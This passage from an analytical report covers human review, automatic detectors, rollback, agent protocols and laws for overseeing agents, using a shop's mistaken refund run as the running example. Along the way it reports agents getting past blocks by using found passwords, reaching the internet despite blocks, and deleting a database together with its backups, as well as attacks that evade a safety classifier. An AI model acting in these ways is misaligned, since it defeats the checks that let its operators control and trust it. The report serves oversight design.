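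These are long-run averages. At 29 requests an hour, if the queue starts empty, the average delay would take several days of continuous work to approach one hour, so delays within a single working day would be shorter. At 24 requests an hour, the delay reaches its long-run average much sooner.

At 29 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average delay from one hour to under three minutes. The first reviewer could achieve most of that reduction alone by spending 100 seconds on each request instead of 120, which would bring the average below nine minutes. But if she saved the time by no longer opening the supplier's file, her manager would see a much shorter queue and might not notice the skipped check.

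Multi-agent systems add to the delay when a job needs several approvals. If a person must separately approve a price change, a customer list, refunds and emails, and each decision takes ten minutes, the job waits 40 minutes.

Agents also send requests in much larger bursts than random arrivals would produce. The employee would need 40 hours to review the 1,200 refunds one by one, but might need only ten minutes to review them as one list. She would also be more likely to find the error in the list, because it lies in the lamp's price, which all the refunds share.

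### Capacity limits and planted errors

Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When requests exceed the limit, the system must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. For the shop's employee, a limit of 24 requests an hour would keep the average decision at ten minutes. At the 25th request, the system could pause the agent that rewrites product descriptions and leave the refund queue alone.

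The limit should depend on how well people review as well as how long agents wait. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they decide. A low rejection rate or very quick decisions may mean that reviewers are approving without looking, but may also mean that the agents are doing well and the requests are simple, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

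An organization can test its reviewers by slipping requests it knows to be wrong into the normal stream and counting how many they catch. Reid and colleagues suggest using invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses. When the right answer to a replay is unclear, experts first take enough time to work it out, and the organization then compares their answer with what reviewers decide under an ordinary load. The difference shows how many errors reviewers miss because of the load.

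A planted error must be harmless even if the reviewer approves it. In the coding experiment, the vendor changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command didn't run it. The shop's harness should likewise mark planted refunds in a place reviewers can't see, and block them from reaching the payment service.

Small tests give only a rough estimate. If the employee catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Planted errors can make her more alert if they are much more common than real ones. It is better to plant a few each week, including some late in long shifts, and combine the results over several months. The tests still cover only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant.

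### False alarms from automatic stops

An automatic detector doesn't tire, but it has the opposite problem when harm is rare. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. A detector raises an alarm for 99% of harmful actions (its sensitivity) and for 1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of a million actions:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

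For each true alarm, there are about 100 false ones. An alarm raises the chance that an action is harmful from 0.01% to about 1%. That justifies a closer look, but if every alarm shut down the agents, nearly all the shutdowns would be mistakes.

Sending every alarm to a person soon brings back the queue. If the refund agent worked continuously at two actions a second, the detector would raise about 73 alarms an hour, more than twice what one employee can handle. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. Making the detector less sensitive reduces the risk of overwhelming operators but increases the risk of missing failures.

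It usually works better to run the detector only where harm is more likely. Suppose the shop runs it only on refunds that follow a steep price cut, and 1 in 100 of those is harmful. The same detector then raises one false alarm for each true one. The shop would need other protection for the remaining refunds, such as a spending limit. The shop can also group alarms by cause, so that 1,200 refunds based on one price produce a single alarm.

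A mild response makes false alarms less disruptive. In Claude Code, an alarm blocks one action, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. This keeps work moving, but the agent may find a harmful alternative, like the agents in Kaya and colleagues' experiments that used a password they had found. For a refund, holding the payment in the queue is safer than letting the agent try again.

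### When a check is worth its cost

Review is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds what it costs:

*p* × *s* × *H* > *c* + *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *s* is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and *H* is the harm done by one that the reviewer misses. The costs are the reviewer's time, *c*, and the delay, *d*.

Suppose the employee costs $30 an hour, 1 refund in 200 is wrong, and she catches 80% of wrong ones. Two minutes of her time cost $1, and the delay costs perhaps $0.20. Reviewing a single $40 refund prevents an expected loss of

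0.005 × 0.8 × $40 = $0.16

so it isn't worth $1.20. Now suppose 1 in 200 lists is wrong. For a $48,000 list, the expected saving is

0.005 × 0.8 × $48,000 = $192

Ten minutes of the reviewer's time cost $5. Even if the delay costs another $50 in complaints, the review is worth the $55 total. But if she caught only 13.6% of wrong lists, like the testers in the coding experiment, the review would save only about $33. A review that seems worthwhile can therefore cost more than it saves when reviewers are overloaded.

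*H* should include only harm that would remain after a rollback, and *p* should include only errors that faster checks don't catch. If the comparison with the supplier's file already stops most wrong prices, human review prevents less harm. The shop should count harm to outsiders in full, even when it doesn't have to pay for it. The delay may also cause harm, for example when it holds up an agent's request to block a stolen credit card.

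Nobody knows *p* for rare disasters, but the shop can calculate how small it would have to be for review to be unnecessary. If losing the customer database would cost $2 million and reviewing a deletion costs $55, approval is worthwhile as long as more than about 1 deletion in 29,000 would be a disaster. No small business could collect enough data to show that its agent is safer than that, so it should require approval.

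### Singapore's four triggers

A company that can't estimate these numbers for every action can start from IMDA's four suggested triggers for human approval:

- High-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- Outlier or atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
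- Limits that users set themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

The lamp refunds would have met at least two of these triggers, because payments are hard to reverse and the agent was paying far more refunds than usual. Taken literally, the trigger for irreversible actions covers each $40 payment. At two payments a second, the shop would need 240 employees working without a break to keep up. IMDA offers the triggers as examples rather than strict rules and acknowledges that continuously overseeing everything agents do is impractical at scale, so the shop can reasonably apply the one for irreversible actions to the list of refunds instead of to each payment.

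How much work the triggers create depends on the agent. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. At that rate, a reviewer who receives 24 requests an hour could cover the irreversible actions of agents that take 3,000 actions an hour. But a model classified the actions, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. A refund agent would probably need approval much more often, because almost everything it does is a payment.

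When nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA recommends denying it by default. That default suits a shop's refunds but not its emergency stops, which should be exempt from approval.

### Sorting the shop's actions

The shop can now match each kind of action to one of four treatments. The action's stakes and reversibility determine how much protection it needs, and speed determines whether a person can provide that protection.

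| Treatment | Suitable for | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic execution with rollback | Frequent actions with low stakes that the shop can reverse | Product descriptions, draft emails, small price changes |
| Delayed execution | Moderate stakes, difficult to reverse, not urgent | Single refunds that follow the shop's policy |
| Agent vote | Moderate stakes, a need for judgement, too many cases for a person | Whether a customer's photo shows a broken lamp |
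| Human approval | High stakes or irreversible effects, rare enough for careful review | Price cuts of more than half, refund lists above $1,000, emails to many customers, deletion of records |

The shop should use a vote only where the agents' errors are unlikely to coincide, which rules out prices from a shared table.

Approval limits have to apply to totals. If the shop requires approval only for single payments above $1,000, the refund agent can pay out $48,000 in $40 refunds without approval. The harness should add up all refunds that result from the same price change and request approval when the sum passes $1,000.

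Under these rules, the cut from $59 to $19 goes to an employee before it takes effect. She compares it with the supplier's file and rejects it, so the planner never builds its list. If the price agent had entered $49, the change would have been small enough to pass without approval. The planner would then have proposed $12,000 in refunds, and the employee could have caught the error when she reviewed them. In an ordinary week with no steep price cuts, she might see only a few requests a day, but single refunds would take half an hour longer because of the queue.

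Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorts its internal IT requests in a similar way. According to IMDA, it scores each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

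Dayos considers everything in the automated group reversible, but that group includes access requests. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, staff can revoke that access two weeks later, but the person may already have read the files.

Software can also assign the level of review. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) presents a system that gives light, standard or full review to tasks on a platform for managing retail chains. Other models do most of the review, but a risky call halts until a person confirms it. The system can raise the level while a task is running, and the agent doing the work can't lower it. Pan and Hou report 46.8% less delay than with full review of every task, at the same level of safety. They measured this on their own platform, and the figure mainly reflects fewer checks by models rather than time saved for human reviewers.

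Their method scores a task from 0 to 1 by the type of action, the number of records it affects, whether it crosses organisational boundaries, and how often similar tasks have failed. Tasks that score above 0.60 are meant to get full review. A list of 1,200 refunds within one company would score at most 0.495 if similar tasks had gone well in the past month. Another model would check the plan beforehand, but the result would go unchecked unless a separate risk check at the point of payment stopped the task for a person to review. Because the score depends on the size and type of the task, a correct list and a wrong one would get the same score.

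### How much autonomy to allow

One argument for giving agents more autonomy is speed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that a user who must approve every change can't start a large task and walk away. The company also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review. But teams that adopt new tools early may already have been more productive, and more changes don't necessarily mean better software.

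They can also argue that human approval is the less safe option. The classifier's performance didn't decline during long sessions. Inside Anthropic, it stopped an agent that was about to shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. Among real sessions that the company's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

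Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. That miss rate matters more as agents take more actions. Many users depend on the same classifier, so an attacker who finds a gap in it can use the same trick on all of them. When Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested the classifier with attacks designed to get through, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

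In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's latest models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the result is probably due mostly to the models rather than to auto mode. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

One argument for mandatory approval is that an employee may know something a classifier doesn't, such as that the lamp cost $59 yesterday or that a customer is in a legal dispute with the shop. She is also less likely than another language model to make the same mistake as the agents. Reid and colleagues add that nobody can penalize an AI system or hold it accountable for what it does, whereas a person who approves a payment can be asked to explain it.

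The best objection to requiring human approval is that a reviewer who isn't paying attention gives the company someone to blame but little protection. If a rule covers too many actions, reviewers either approve by reflex or find a way to switch the requests off. This is a good argument against requiring approval for everything, but a weaker one against requiring it for a few large decisions. Anthropic's experiment placed one dangerous command among many routine requests. It didn't test a rested employee who sees ten well-explained requests a day, which is the kind of review the shop would rely on for its largest payments.

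## What current protocols, products and laws provide, and why the gaps are rated severe

To follow its rules, the shop must be able to hold a payment, count votes and pass a decision to an employee. It would have to build much of this itself, because agent protocols, commercial tools and laws each cover only part of it.

### What agent protocols leave out

An agent protocol supplies the common message format that agents from two firms need to do business. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) checked five protocols for six features that agents would need to make decisions as a group: membership rules, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, human escalation (passing a decision from the agents to a person under stated conditions), and a tamper-evident log from which others can reconstruct the decision.

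| Protocol | Main purpose | Features it partly covers |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools and data | Log |
| A2A | Finding other agents and giving them tasks | Membership |
| ACP | Structured messages and negotiation | Membership, debate |
| ANP | Routing messages between agents | None |
| ERC-8004 | Recording agents' identity and reputation on a blockchain | Membership, log |

None of the five fully covers any feature, and none has voting, a record of dissent or human escalation.

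The finding on human escalation depends on a strict definition. MCP lets a server ask the user for input while a tool is running, and A2A can send a task to an agent with a person behind it. Kang and Diponegoro don't count either feature as escalation because neither protocol specifies when a person must decide, such as when the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6. The shop could still use MCP to ask an employee about a $19 lamp. But if it wanted a supplier's agents to refer large orders to a person, the two firms would have to agree on their own rules.

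The same applies to voting. Kang and Diponegoro rated only what the specifications define, and they acknowledge that firms can build more on top. Agents can send votes as ordinary messages, but the protocol treats a vote like any other text and doesn't check whether the sender may vote or has already voted. A firm that runs all its own agents can add these checks in its harness. A standard would help most when agents from two firms vote together, because both firms would have to adopt the same checks. A2A allows extensions that could provide such a standard, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed any for group decisions.

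Kang and Diponegoro's comparison doesn't rate how well the protocols support rollback or stopping. It covers the specifications as of June 2026, and they thought the gap could narrow considerably within six to twelve months. Kang works for the consultancy DoiT International, and the line between "partial" and "absent" is partly a matter of judgement.

### Rollback in research

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works, including 27 that deal with rollback. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds after stored information has become corrupted, or what resources recovery requires.

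Looking in the wrong places is unlikely to explain the small number of works on rollback, since most search rounds deliberately targeted topics such as rollback, deletion and authority, as well as related work on databases and distributed systems. Even so, the share of works that deal with rollback rose only from zero in 2023 to just under 10% in 2026. Cordon and AgentRewind report recovery results, but only for files and unfinished tasks, so the shop would still have little evidence on how to remove a false price that had spread through its agents' shared memory.

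### What commercial tools offer

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) reviews the documentation of 22 tools for running agents and sorts controls into four layers: the individual agent, groups of agents, human supervision, and the operation of many agents at scale. Human supervision includes approval steps, kill switches and ways to rewind an agent's actions. The table shows how the tools did on that layer.

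| Type of tool | Full coverage | Partial coverage | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and gateways that check agents' inputs and calls | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Software that runs and coordinates agents | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All 22 tools | 8 | 10 | 4 |

The tools that show people what agents are doing are mostly separate from those that let people intervene. An employee might see a spike in refunds in one product but need a different one to stop the refunds. A company that has bought only a filter and a monitoring tool may have less control than it thinks.

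"Full coverage" is also a generous label. Telukunta and colleagues looked for at least one type of control in each layer, so a tool might get the label because it has an approval step, even if it offers no way to undo an action.

Coverage was worst for the layer that deals with groups of agents, which includes tracking which agents influence one another, detecting errors that spread, and controlling what agents write to shared memory. No tool covered this layer fully, and only three covered it partly. Telukunta and colleagues also scored 35 companies' public descriptions of their agents and found none of these controls in any description. However, they counted a control as missing if a company didn't mention it, and companies have little reason to publish details of their safeguards.

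A documented control may not work in practice. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approval step that exists in the code but is switched off by a setting in live use. The paper's rating system gives a released agent between 0 and 7 stripes, with no more than two unless there is evidence from actual runs. Naik and colleagues tried the system on the code and documentation of 30 public agents. Seventeen earned one stripe, one earned two, and the other twelve results were uncertain because the AI models rating the agents hadn't seen all the necessary files.

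AgentStripes sets out rules for a convincing test of an approval step. The tester has to reach every tool that can take a consequential action, include attacks with hidden instructions, and repeat each scenario at least five times. The agent passes only if no action goes ahead without the promised approval or restriction. AgentStripes has no comparable test for an emergency stop or a rollback. A test of the shop's emergency stop could start several sub-agents and schedule a job for later, then check that no payment leaves the shop after an employee presses the button.

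ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals reported having no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. Some may have a working stop that nobody has tested.

None of these studies independently tests whether a commercial stop or rewind product works. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Kaya and colleagues, which tested the recovery functions of widely used databases against scripted mistakes. It supports keeping backups, but provides little evidence about products that promise to reverse an agent's actions across several services.

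### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, these people must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Article 14 covers human override much better than rollback or consensus. It doesn't set out how to undo effects that have already reached other people, and recovering 1,200 payments is harder than reversing an output such as a decision to refuse a loan. It also doesn't require agents to agree before they act. Its nearest equivalent to a vote is among people. For certain systems that identify individuals remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for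 policing and border control.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Telukunta and colleagues still give the earlier date of August 2026.

Many agents may never fall under Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but a system is high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or serves one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that issues refunds for lamps would probably not be high-risk, though a similar agent that marks exams might be.

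Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly because they are meant to work largely without people. Their opening example is a vending machine run by Anthropic's model Claude. Even after Anthropic improved the set-up and added a second AI agent as "CEO", the version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses came from a long series of poor decisions, so a person with the power to stop the system would have had trouble knowing when to use it.

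Responsibility is also hard to assign, because one company may supply the model, another the agent software, and the shop may run the result. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents increase the differences in what each of them knows. The shop sees the refunds but may not know why the model misreads supplier files, and the model's developer never sees those files.

Even where Article 14 applies, somebody has to judge whether oversight is effective. Telukunta and colleagues propose a test based on the law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. It holds that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to deal with. They write the condition as

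people's variety × gain ≥ agents' variety at its peak

Variety is the range of situations or responses, and gain is how far tools extend what people can handle. Variety is hard to measure, but the number of decisions is a rough measure. Reviewing every refund would take 240 employees, so a single reviewer needs a gain of at least 240. A list that combines 1,200 refunds into one request provides more than enough. By this standard, a stop button doesn't make oversight effective if nobody can follow what the agents are doing.

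### Bills in the US Congress

ITPro describes several US bills from the summer and autumn of 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in late July, would require developers to slow, suspend or shut down AI systems that risk causing catastrophic damage. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards and guidelines for controlling agents.

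Two other bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one of them. Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced the other on 24 September. None of the bills had become law when ITPro published its article, and ITPro thought that could take months.

The model's developer would control this kind of kill switch, but the shop needs a way to stop its own refund agent. The developer's switch may even conflict with the shop's needs. If the developer shuts down the model for reasons unrelated to the shop, the shop's agents stop too, perhaps halfway through moving customer accounts.

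Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight, especially if the developer acts too readily or without clear standards. He advises firms not to depend on a single provider. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which also sells security software, adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models. A law that makes the public safer could therefore mean that the shop has to prepare for more interruptions, by creating safe states and keeping staff who can issue refunds by hand.

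### How analysts rate severity

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, rate agent failures by four criteria: how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and how easily people could have detected the problem before it did harm. Two of the failures described earlier show how the criteria work:

| Criterion | Wrong lamp price | Deleted database at PocketOS |
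|---|---|---|
| Scope | One shop and 1,200 customers | Everyone who depended on the database |
| Reversibility | Complete for the price table, partial for the refunds | Possible only because the hosting provider had its own backups |
| Autonomy | No person approved the price or the refunds | No person approved the deletion |
| Detectability before harm | Good, if software compares prices with the supplier's file | Poor, because one action did all the damage |

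This explains how a missing safety net can worsen the severity ratings of many failures. Without rollback, harm is harder to reverse. Without human approval or a way to stop them, agents act more independently. A vote can make errors easier to detect, but only if the voters check different evidence. Lists of failures therefore rarely include the missing safety net itself.

Syed and colleagues list twelve examples and rate all of them either "critical" or "high". They rate a cloud misconfiguration that spreads and destroys data as critical. They rate an agent that deletes active files because their names match "old" as high, along with a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to a service. None of the twelve is a missing rollback, override or consensus mechanism. The researchers assume a typical high-stakes setting and describe the ratings as illustrations based on their own judgement. Because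 the list has no lower ratings, it offers little help in deciding what to fix first.

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which considers each way a system can fail, along with its causes, effects and controls. In the traditional version, they score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect. The shop might score the lamp error like this:

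6 × 4 × 8 = 192

An automatic price check could reduce the detection score from 8 to 2, which would lower the product to 48. A rollback that recovered some of the money would lower the severity score instead.

Multiplying the scores can mislead because very different failures may get the same result. A disaster scored 10 × 2 × 3 and a nuisance scored 3 × 4 × 5 both come to 60. An organisation should look at the severity score separately before ranking failures by the product.

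Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt FMEA to AI but don't assign such scores. They name the lack of rollback as one cause of unsafe actions, together with unclear procedures, excessive permissions and mistaken targets. Their general measure of risk is

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity when one occurs

They warn that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An average from a few hundred failures could therefore badly underestimate the risk if none of them were catastrophic.

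### Severity, likelihood and the size of a gap

People often use "severe" to mean how bad a harm would be, how likely it is, or how much protection is missing. It helps to separate these meanings because risks rated equally severe can differ in likelihood. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts gave dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers the same average severity, 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. But they put the probability of a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition.

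The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual, but put only five above 10% with realistic countermeasures. The difference roughly measures how much protection they thought was missing. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert beliefs rather than measured frequencies. The survey covers broad risks and does not rate rollback, override or consensus.

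For a particular safeguard, the shop can estimate the size of the gap as

expected saving per year = failures per year × (loss without the safeguard − loss with it)

Suppose an automatic limit would stop a run of wrong refunds after 60 seconds, reducing the loss from $48,000 to $4,800. The missing limit costs the shop an average of $43,200 a year if such a run happens once a year, but $864 a year if it happens once in fifty years. Each incident is equally severe in both cases, but the shop has much more reason to add the limit quickly if the runs happen every year.

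### Grades that name these mechanisms

AgentStripes is more specific because it grades individual safeguards by how much harm a weakness in them could cause:

| Safeguard | Severity of a weakness | Effect on an agent's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions need approval or have other strict limits | High | A weakness limits the agent to one stripe |
| Someone can pause or stop a run from outside | Medium | Counts towards the score |
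| An emergency stop halts ongoing work | Medium | Counts only if it raises the score |
| Actions can be undone, compensated for or held for confirmation | Medium | Counts only if it raises the score |
| Agents delegate work within defined limits | Medium | Counts only if it raises the score |

Consensus has no grade. The grades don't support calling the lack of a rollback or an emergency stop severe, and only the safeguard that works before an action gets the top grade. Naik and colleagues explain that grade by saying that nobody can undo a mistake in a real action. That reasoning makes prevention more important, but it also makes recovery valuable wherever possible.

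An agent without an emergency stop or any way to undo its actions loses no points for either, because Naik and colleagues considered these safeguards too uncommon to penalise agents that lack them. The effect would be small even if they did count. A high-severity safeguard has a weight of 3, a medium one 2 and a low one 1. For an agent to which all 31 established safeguards apply, the weights add up to 57. If that agent scored 50 out of 100, counting both missing safeguards as zero would lower its score to

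50 × 57 / (57 + 2 + 2) ≈ 46.7

Naik and colleagues set the grades and weights themselves, without outside experts, and say that none has been calibrated. All five work for the company Algen.AI, four of them exclusively. Their grades are therefore weak evidence that a missing stop is only a medium problem, just as the ratings by Syed and colleagues are weak evidence that every failure deserves a high or critical rating.

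### Why nobody has checked the ratings against losses

No record of agent incidents is comparable to the years of claims that insurers can use to check their estimates of fire risk. The largest collection among these sources, described in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), contains 487 public records from 2022 to 2026. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses and safeguard performance out of their analysis because too few records include them.

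The registry also can't show how often agents fail. Of 336 records in which a system based on generative AI took an action itself, 81 (24%) involved actual harm, and most of the rest were demonstrations or security flaws that researchers had reported. The 24% figure depends on what people chose to publish, and nobody knows how many agents were running without incident.

Harm occurred in 8% of the records for agents that needed human approval and 54% of those for fully autonomous agents, but the difference may reflect the kinds of cases people reported rather than any benefit of approval. The records for agents that needed approval were mainly flaws and demonstrations, which hardly ever involve actual harm. They included only one real attack and one failure without an attacker, compared with 33 such cases for fully autonomous agents.

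To check a severity rating, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents completed, how much harm each failure caused, which safeguards were in place and whether they worked. Pan and colleagues recommend logs that record most of this, including recovery results. The shop could start by recording how much it lost in each incident and how much it recovered. It would have too few incidents to measure the risk of a disaster, but several hundred shops that pooled their records could learn much about wrong refunds.

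### The last defence or the first

Besides the ratings, one reason to call these gaps severe is that a stop or a backup can work even if nobody foresaw the cause of a failure, while prevention has to anticipate a mistake or at least recognise it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents reached the internet even though OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about. When prevention fails like this, Pan and colleagues rely on escalation to people, reversible operations and shutdown, and a system without any of these has nothing left to limit the damage.

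One objection is that a company with limited money should prevent mistakes first. Prevention can avoid all the harm, while recovery usually starts after some has occurred and can't take back a sent email. The incident study by Telukunta and colleagues offers some support. They assigned each of 62 failures to the first layer of controls that could have interrupted it, and for 52 that layer was the individual agent. Better limits on a single agent might have been enough in these cases.

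However, 36 of those 52 failures also involved a weakness in human supervision, so the agent's own controls were often not the only failure. The layer for individual agents also isn't purely preventive, because it includes automatic circuit breakers that shut down a misbehaving agent. The classification is uncertain because AI models did the initial coding and Telukunta settled the disagreements.

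Suppose a shop's agents would make 100 mistakes a year that cost $10,000 each, and checks catch 95 of them. The remaining five cost $50,000. A rollback that recovers 60% of each loss would save $30,000. Improving the checks to catch 98 mistakes would save the same amount, so the shop should choose whichever is cheaper.

If the checks catch only 60 mistakes, the remaining 40 cost $400,000 and the same rollback saves $240,000. Recovery is therefore worth more when prevention is poor, as it is likely to be for new agents whose mistakes nobody has seen before. If the losses can't be recovered at all, the rollback saves nothing and the money should go to checks, approval or delays.

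The calculation assumes that the rollback works equally well on whatever gets past the checks, but the same fault can make both fail. An agent with too many rights can delete a database and its backups, as happened at PocketOS, and a wrong price that passes every check may also be in the latest backup. A second defence that fails in the same cases as the first adds little, so a backup in a separate account or a spending limit outside the agents' control may protect the shop more than another model that reviews their work.
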